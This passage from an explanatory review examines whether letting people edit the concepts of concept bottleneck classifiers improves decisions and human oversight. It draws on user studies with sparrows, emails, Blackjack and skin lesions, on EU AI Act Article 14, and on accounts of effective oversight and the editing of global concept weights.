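With the weaker model, people who edited concepts did better than those who could have but didn't, by 8.6 points without the heat map and 3.1 points with it. With the accurate model, they did no better or slightly worse. This makes sense, because the accurate model got 99.8 per cent of its concepts right, leaving almost nothing to correct. The groups are small, however, and people again chose whether to edit. With the accurate model, people who could edit averaged between 83 and 87 per cent, whether or not they did so, compared with 91.0 per cent for people who could only read the concepts.

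No group came near the accurate model's 98.9 per cent, and participants would have done much better by following all of its suggestions. Some people exceeded the model's test accuracy, but only with the weaker model. Even that comparison is approximate, because the cards they received were not the test set.

### Twelve clinicians and ten lesions

In their other study, Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 of the SkinCon concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". It was 88.5 per cent accurate on its test data but only 70 per cent on the ten photographs. Everyone could edit the concepts, and half also saw a heat map.

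The clinicians were right 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the model. Nobody diagnosed the lesions without the model, so it is unknown whether it helped them. Seven of the 12 clinicians edited at least one concept, and two people made almost 60 of the 93 edits. Clinicians who edited scored 78.6 per cent and those who didn't scored 78.0, a negligible difference.

The difference was clearer in how often the clinicians agreed with the model. They agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time on the cases where they edited something, compared with 81.8 per cent on the other cases (p = 0.03, again one-sided). Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, because 65.6 per cent is close to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent, while 81.8 per cent is well above it.

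This interpretation has two problems. Clinicians may have used the sliders because they already doubted the model's diagnosis. They could also agree with the model at the right rate but on the wrong cases. Suppose the model is right on seven of ten lesions, and a clinician agrees with it on seven. If those are the seven correct diagnoses, she gets all ten lesions right. If she agrees on four correct diagnoses and all three wrong ones, she gets only four right.

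### Correcting an entry and testing the model

People edit concepts either to correct them or to test the model. A clinician may enter "streaks" because she sees them, or she may enter it without seeing any, to find out whether the diagnosis depends on it. She wants a correction to stay in place, but she should undo a test edit once she has the answer.

Furby and colleagues tried to separate these uses by how people moved the sliders. They counted an edit as an error correction if a person changed the concept only once on that case and moved it to within 0.1 of either end of the scale. They counted all other edits as feature adjustments, such as trying several values or choosing one in the middle.

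| | Error corrections | Feature adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack, accurate model | 11 | 73 |
| Blackjack, weaker model | 72 | 87 |
| Dermatology, no heat map | 48 | 34 |
| Dermatology, with heat map | 0 | 11 |

About 13 per cent of edits looked like corrections with the accurate Blackjack model, compared with 45 per cent with the weaker one. People seem to have corrected more when the model made more errors. The classification is rough, because someone who pushes a slider to the end out of curiosity counts as correcting an error, and a hesitant clinician who settles on 0.7 counts as adjusting a feature. People returned the concept to near its original value after 60 of the 243 Blackjack edits and 11 of the 93 dermatology edits.

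In Blackjack, people gradually stopped editing concepts the model had right, but kept editing the wrong ones at a steady rate of about two per move. Furby and colleagues think people first learned how the model responded and then saved their effort for errors, though they acknowledge that fading novelty may explain some of the decline.

Testing can be useful even when the person enters a value they know to be false. If switching a doubtful concept leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the clinician needn't spend time settling it. In the dermatology study, 79 of the 93 edits left the model's label unchanged. Furby and colleagues add that people had to try one concept after another to gain this understanding, which may not be practical in many settings.

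A system that treats every edit as a correction will misclassify these tests. When the computed label is final, a false value left in place after a test becomes an error in the decision. Researchers who score the edited concept lists for accuracy will also count a deliberate test as a mistake. In their instructions, Bogani and colleagues encouraged people to explore how the label would change, and also asked them to adjust the boxes to match their own view, even when they already agreed with the label. A second click restored the original value, but nothing recorded why a person had clicked.

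Even so, participants in that experiment changed a larger share of the wrong entries than of the right ones (33 against 5 per cent for the sparrows, and 22 against 9 per cent for the emails). But right entries are usually much more common than wrong ones, so most edits can still introduce errors. If one of an email's six entries is wrong, participants will on average make 0.22 changes to the wrong entry and 0.45 changes to the five right ones. About two in three edits would then replace a right value with a wrong one, at least until the person clicked again.

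### Trust, confidence and agreement

People can trust a model more without making better decisions, so trust and decision quality need to be measured separately. Bogani and colleagues used an eight-statement questionnaire and found no significant difference in overall trust between people given label-only advice, fixed concepts or editable concepts. But people who had edited at least once were less inclined than the label-only group to agree with one statement, that the system could do the task better than a human novice. Their median ratings were 4 against 5 on the sparrows and 3.5 against 4 on the emails. They had seen the concept detector make mistakes, which the label-only group could not see.

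This lower trust can be justified and still lead to worse decisions if people reject correct labels because of errors that didn't affect the label. The researchers looked for this in the sparrow photographs that the model had classified correctly. When people could only read the concepts, their odds of following the correct label were 0.72 times as high with each additional wrong entry. The odds didn't decline when people could edit the concepts. The difference between the two conditions was just significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant by itself, and no photograph had more than two wrong entries. One possible explanation is that only people who can edit can find out that an error didn't matter, by fixing it and seeing the label stay the same.

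Sparrow participants who could edit the concepts were more confident in their answers than those with no support, but not more confident than those who saw only the label. Confidence in the email judgements did not differ between conditions.

Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a proxy for trust and concluded from the Blackjack results that editing could lead to over-trust. People agreed with the model on 86.7 per cent of the moves where they had edited concepts, against 77.1 per cent of other moves. However, this measure counts a match with either the original suggestion or one the model produced after an edit, so a player who adjusts the concepts until the model recommends the move she already wanted to make would count as trusting it more. The percentages imply that people edited on 60 moves and matched the original suggestion on 46 of them, or 76.7 per cent, which is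 almost the same as the rate on moves without edits. The increase came from six further moves on which people agreed only with a suggestion the model produced after their edits.

The paper's discussion of Blackjack also compares participants' agreement with the wrong figures. It gives the models' accuracy as 99.8 and 96.4 per cent, which is how often they got the concepts right. The models suggested the right move 98.9 and 81.3 per cent of the time. Participants agreed with the accurate model on 80.1 per cent of moves and with the weaker one on 74.6 per cent, so on average they relied on both models too little, and by a wide margin with the accurate one.

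The questionnaires on explanation quality show another drawback of editing. Blackjack players who edited concepts gave an average rating of 2.96 out of 5 to a statement that the explanations were free of inconsistencies, compared with 3.42 among those who could have edited but didn't. According to the paper, the edits may have exposed a mismatch between how the model decided and how the players did. People who only read the concepts of the accurate model rated its explanations highest overall.

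### Dermatologists who could read the concepts

Studies with more clinicians have tested concepts as explanations for them to read. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Most used images, such as heat maps, to explain the diagnosis, and 8 used text based on concepts dermatologists know.

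Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names the features behind a diagnosis and marks their locations. Their three-phase study had 116 participating clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Compared with a conventional AI system, the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The researchers also set out to measure accuracy, but in their summary of the findings they do not report an improvement over conventional AI.

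In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and ordinary moles, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles diagnosed correctly, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent with explanations (p = 0.013). On 16 images, that 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

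Everyone saw the same images in both phases, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at each lesion. The study had no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system and when lesions were complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This fits the idea that people examine a case more closely when they doubt the AI, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused or resolved the doubt.

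The 2025 system also differs from a plain bottleneck model. To improve its diagnoses, Chanda and colleagues added an output layer and trained it on images with and without concept annotations, so the diagnosis may not depend on the named features alone. Participants could not change the features. Furby and colleagues' 12 participants were the only clinicians in these studies who could edit the concepts, and that study had no label-only or unaided group.

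### Why the simulated gains shrink

The gains seen in simulations were small or absent when people did the editing. The sparrow experiment shows where some of the difference goes.

If the model misclassified 20 of 100 sparrow photographs, a program that entered the recorded value of every concept would probably fix nearly all 20, judging by the label predictor's perfect score on the test set. The participants changed only a third of the wrong entries. About a third of the participants never edited anything, and the rest changed about half of the wrong entries, even though there were only six concepts, all clearly visible. If each misclassified photograph had one wrong entry that decided the label, edits at this rate would fix about 7 of the 20. If two entries both needed changing and people noticed them independently, edits would fix about 2. These estimates exclude the correct entries that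 people changed, and some of those changes would have made correct labels wrong.

The other reason is that participants already knew some of the answers. Without any support, they correctly classified about 14 of the 20 birds that the model misclassified. A simulation counts all 20 as gains from correction because it compares the corrected model with the uncorrected one. When a person makes the final decision, a correction helps only on birds she would otherwise have got wrong, which is about 6 for someone working alone. Label-only advice raises that number to about 9 by misleading people on birds they could have classified themselves. Some of the errors that the editing control can fix are therefore caused by showing the label.

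Correcting a model's concepts doesn't always improve its label. In Furby and colleagues' dermatology study, the clinicians' edits generally raised or maintained the accuracy of the concept list, but the model's diagnoses mostly stayed as accurate as before or became less accurate. Edits to the weaker Blackjack model's concepts also generally raised or maintained their accuracy, but there the suggested moves held steady or improved. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models and the participants gave weight to different concepts. The 22 skin concepts may also contain too little information about whether a lesion is malignant, in which case correcting them could not settle the diagnosis. Clinicians edited the concepts for only 32 of the 120 diagnoses, which is too few to distinguish these explanations from chance.

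Other kinds of interactive control have had mixed results too. Furby and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people helped to classify images. Those who could choose which parts of the image the model focused on were right 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for those who received fixed predictions. Participants often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

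A recommender system by Mysore and colleagues did much better. It suggests documents based on a list of concepts that describes the reader's interests. When people edited their own lists, recommendation accuracy rose by 20 to 47 per cent. These readers had an advantage that the sparrow participants lacked, because nobody knows a person's interests better than she does. The system also uses her edits directly to compute the recommendations, so she doesn't have to decide whether to believe a revised label.

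## Whether correcting single cases amounts to overseeing a classifier

The participants in these experiments dealt with one email, bird or lesion at a time. Verghese and colleagues make a larger claim, that concept models can support human oversight in high-risk settings. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. That person may step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust the system's parameters.

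Keeping a classifier safe in use involves correcting single cases, noticing recurring faults, and changing or stopping the system. Suppose a lesion classifier often misses streaks on hairy skin. A clinician corrects a single case by entering the streaks they see on one patient. Someone notices the recurring fault when they realise that the misses cluster on hairy skin. A developer can change the system by retraining the detector, or a hospital can stop it by withdrawing the classifier.

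People can correct cases well without ever doing the other tasks. If the detector makes this error 100 times a year and twenty clinicians share the patients equally, each encounters it about five times, more than two months apart on average. They might correct all 100 labels without anyone learning that the detector has a fault.

Writers disagree about which of these tasks to call oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses the term only for a person's judgement when an algorithm makes a specific prediction. Sterz and colleagues also include changes to parameters, but they treat performance monitoring and engineering decisions as separate duties that the same person may have. Under either definition, someone has to notice the missed streaks and get the detector fixed.

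### What EU law requires

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Sterz and colleagues quote the main list from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

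- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or not use the system at all;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt.

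A button that rejects the label would satisfy (d), so the law doesn't require anything like an editable concept list. Concepts help more with (c), because they show a clinician what the model found in the image. They may also help clinicians understand the system's input, which Sterz and colleagues point out is missing from the law's list.

Seeing one patient's concepts does little for (a), since it doesn't show how often the streaks detector fails or for which patients. As for (b), awareness may not be enough. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

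The Act's preamble also covers more than single decisions. Under Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, people should be able to oversee how a high-risk system functions and ensure that someone addresses its effects over its whole lifecycle.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in education, employment and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. A high-risk classifier that marks school essays would therefore normally come under Article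 14 in 2027, and a melanoma classifier sold as a medical device in 2028.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The legal list doesn't explain when oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if all of them hold:

- causal power: some available action would make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
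- epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose that action;
- self-control: the person can decide on the action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are each a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, anyone who has all three is also morally responsible for the outcome.

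An editable concept list gives a clinician causal power over one label, provided that the label depends on the entries. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An entry is a pseudo-option if its concept has zero weight, or if the network predicts the concepts and the label through separate outputs. The clinician has no power over the recurring fault unless someone acts on her reports. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if staff can override the output and forward problems to the provider. Clinicians who use a concept model also need a way to forward problems.

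Concepts improve epistemic access by showing part of what the model has recorded about the case. But an overseer also needs to know what an intervention will do, and even an accurate correction can make the label worse. She can switch an entry back and forth to see how the label changes, but she can't learn from this which label is right. She also can't tell from one case whether the missed streaks are an isolated error.

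Self-control includes being able to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. Checking concepts could be similarly uneventful. If a detector is wrong on 3 per cent of cases, a person who checks one entry per case will confirm about 32 correct entries for every error. A policy of selecting doubtful entries should help, because it makes errors more frequent among the entries checked. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates self-control to job design and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy for overseers.

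Concept editing can make bad intentions harder to detect. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. If the system used concepts, the same person could switch "leadership experience" from yes to no and let the model compute the rejection. In the records, this would look like an ordinary correction, so someone would have to check a sample of the edits against the applications to detect it.

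Well-meaning people can also have conflicting duties. A manager who must hire the best candidates and prevent unfairness may put hiring first. Someone who has to write a report after every override may be reluctant to correct a wrong label. A concept edit might reduce that reluctance, because an edit such as "streaks present" already records a reason for the override.

### Whether oversight duties protect people or the system

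Green doubts that such conditions can be met reliably in practice. He examined 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms and compared the expectations in them with evidence of what people do. He found that people often follow wrong advice and override good advice. In several US jurisdictions, for instance, judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

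Green also objects that a duty to oversee can make matters worse. An agency can defend a doubtful system by pointing out that a person has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said that the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", though he had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, since they chose to use the technology.

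A concept display could make it easier to shift blame in this way. If a clinician leaves "no streaks" unchanged and the patient turns out to have a melanoma, the vendor can produce a record that she saw and accepted the entry. But on a list of 112 concepts, that record is poor evidence that she examined the lesion for streaks. She has a defence under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because she is responsible only if she could have known about the error and acted on it, and their account also allows the deployer to share responsibility. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than participants who had a meaningful choice.

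One reply is that better tools and testing can make oversight work. Sterz and colleagues urge critics to specify what would make oversight effective before dismissing it, and they cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green accepts that some improvement is likely, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough, and each applies differently to concept models.

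The first problem is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask people to check the predictions. Concept correction partly addresses this, but only for concepts that the clinician identifies more accurately than the detector does.

Green also argues that oversight policies call for both consistent rules and individual discretion without addressing the conflict between them. A concept model can partly separate the two, because it applies the same rule to everyone while people judge whether each concept is present. But a person who corrects only concepts can't respond to a circumstance that isn't among the model's concepts.

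His remaining reason is that better oversight would make it harder to oppose systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate, as critics say of predictive policing. Improving the concepts cannot answer this objection, because the dispute is about whether to use the system at all.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. An agency that wanted to rely on concept editing would have little such evidence so far. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people who could edit concepts were hardly more accurate than people who could only read them.

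### Using corrections to find a faulty detector

Storing and analysing corrections can help people notice recurring faults. Sterz and colleagues list log files among the features that could improve an overseer's knowledge of a system. In a concept model, a log can show which detector needs attention.

Suppose a clinic draws a random sample of 2,000 lesions, and clinicians record all three concepts for each lesion before they see the model's values. The table gives hypothetical figures for how often the clinicians disagreed with the model.

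| Concept | Clear skin (1,600 lesions) | Hairy skin (400 lesions) |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 32 (2%) | 72 (18%) |
| Dots | 64 (4%) | 16 (4%) |
| Regular network | 48 (3%) | 12 (3%) |

Across all 2,000 lesions, the disagreement rate is 5 per cent for streaks and 4 per cent for dots, which is unlikely to attract attention. Splitting the sample by skin type reveals the fault. A log of rejected diagnoses might also show more rejections on hairy skin, but it wouldn't show that streaks were the cause. The split is possible only if somebody has recorded which patients had hairy skin, or thinks to check the misread images for a common feature.

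A developer could use later biopsy results to find other kinds of fault. If clinicians confirm every concept but the diagnosis is still wrong, the list may lack a concept or the label predictor may weigh the concepts badly. If accurate corrections often move the diagnosis away from the biopsy result, the model shows intervention harm.

A log of everyday corrections would be harder to interpret than this sample. Some edits are mistakes and others only test the model, so the interface should let people mark the tests. A selection policy also selects few of the detector's confident errors, which is why the clinic in the example drew its lesions at random. Seeing the model's answer first could make clinicians more likely to agree with it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that people might receive the output only after making up their own minds. Even a well-designed log will miss errors that the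 clinicians and the detector share.

### Changing the model through its concepts

Someone who finds a fault in a concept model can change the model without retraining it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish local edits, which correct a concept for one input, from global edits, which change a concept's weight and so affect every input.

Global edits have been tested on classifiers that had learned a misleading cue. In one case, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. The simplest edit sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. Since this lowers the total weight behind "table" compared with the other classes, a second version scales up the remaining weights to compensate. If the weights were 2 for dog, 1.5 for legs and 0.5 for wood, removing dog and rescaling would give 0, 3 and 1, which still add up to 4.

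Across ten such cases, removing the known cue raised accuracy on the affected class from 65.6 to 68.6 per cent, and rescaling raised it to 75.0. Fine-tuning the model on pictures without the cue raised it to 85.9 per cent, but required new data, which the edits do not. A hybrid model with a residual pathway improved less, from 65.7 to 71.3 per cent, presumably because the residual still contained information about the dog.

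In practice, the misleading cue may be unknown. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore recruited 30 volunteers, mainly machine learning practitioners and researchers, and gave each nine classifiers to edit. The volunteers saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and removed any that they thought would hinder the model in the real world. They didn't know which cue the researchers had planted, and they learned how accurate the models were only after finishing all nine.

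| Accuracy on the affected class (%) | Plain model | With residual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Concepts removed by the volunteers | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Concepts removed by a program that used test data | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pictures without the cue | 82.4 | 85.6 |

The volunteers removed 3.65 concepts on average and took 34 seconds per classifier. All 30 improved average accuracy across the nine classifiers, and 8 improved every classifier. The benefit varied a lot between classifiers. With the residual pathway, accuracy on keyboards that had always appeared with cats in training rose from 52 to 79 per cent, while accuracy on paintings that had appeared with lamps stayed at 64 per cent. The residual pathway did little harm here, unlike in the earlier test, which used a different set of concepts.

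These are much larger gains than people achieved by editing concepts one case at a time. But the researchers had told the volunteers which class to work on, and it takes no special knowledge to see that cats are irrelevant to recognizing keyboards. It would be much harder to judge from a list of weights whether a lesion classifier relies too heavily on a blue-whitish veil. The volunteers also didn't find the faults by correcting cases, so the study doesn't show that a log of corrections leads people to the right edit.

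A mistaken global edit also does more damage than a mistaken correction to a single case, because it affects every later patient. Removing concepts at random made the models slightly less accurate. A hospital would therefore want to test an edited model on known cases before using it, and to limit who can change the weights.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, automated the search for concepts to remove. Their method improves an existing black-box classifier in four steps:

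1. A program finds classes that the classifier often confuses with each other.
2. It trains a small concept model to imitate the classifier on those classes, using concepts written by a language model.
3. It removes the concepts that contribute most to wrong answers by setting their weights to zero.
4. It trains the original classifier to imitate the edited concept model on the confused classes, while keeping its other predictions as they were.

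The best result was a rise in accuracy from 80.92 to 83.56 per cent on a set of everyday images. The average gain for each of the six network types was about 1 point. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra training rather than from choosing the right concepts, because in six comparisons removing random concepts also raised accuracy, by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for the chosen ones.

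People had little part in the process. Thirty paid volunteers rated the chosen concepts afterwards, but they didn't decide what to remove. Their ratings suggested that people also find these concepts misleading. The finished classifier is still a black box. Xiong and colleagues' method can repair a recurring fault, but it doesn't give a clinician any concepts to correct on the next patient.

### What the overseer cannot see

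A concept list can look like a full account of the model's reasons even when leakage or residual pathways bring in evidence that the list doesn't name. If the model adds the residual to the concepts' contribution, an interface could at least show the residual's size. A clinician who saw that unnamed evidence had contributed −1.5 to the score would know that the listed concepts did not determine the score alone, although she still couldn't tell what that evidence was.

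Clinicians will find it harder to flag a consideration that is missing from the model's list of concepts, such as a lesion's recent growth, because the model has no value for it. The list may also make them less likely to think of it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing an algorithm's risk score. A list of streaks, dots and pigment could draw attention away from growth in the same way.

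Some faults in a classifier appear only when cases are compared across patients. If the classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin, every concept list looks normal by itself. Finding the difference requires records of skin tone and later diagnoses, which a concept display doesn't provide.

### Evidence from systems in use

The participants in the studies by Bogani, Furby, Yuksekgonul and colleagues worked with models that nobody was using for real decisions. The studies therefore cannot show whether people who correct a deployed classifier's concepts keep checking them after months in which most entries were right.

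Green reviews mixed evidence from deployed systems in which people accepted or rejected a whole score or match. Staff who used a risk score to screen reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. But police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

Skirzyński and colleagues consider the shortage of data with concept labels the biggest barrier to using concept bottleneck models in practice. In the language-model version, a rule acts on the answers to fixed questions. Developers design this version to work inside software, for example to decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. A person could correct one of the answers, as a clinician corrects an entry for streaks. But if the software acts before anyone reads the answers, people can oversee it only by reviewing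 logs afterwards and changing the questions or the rule.
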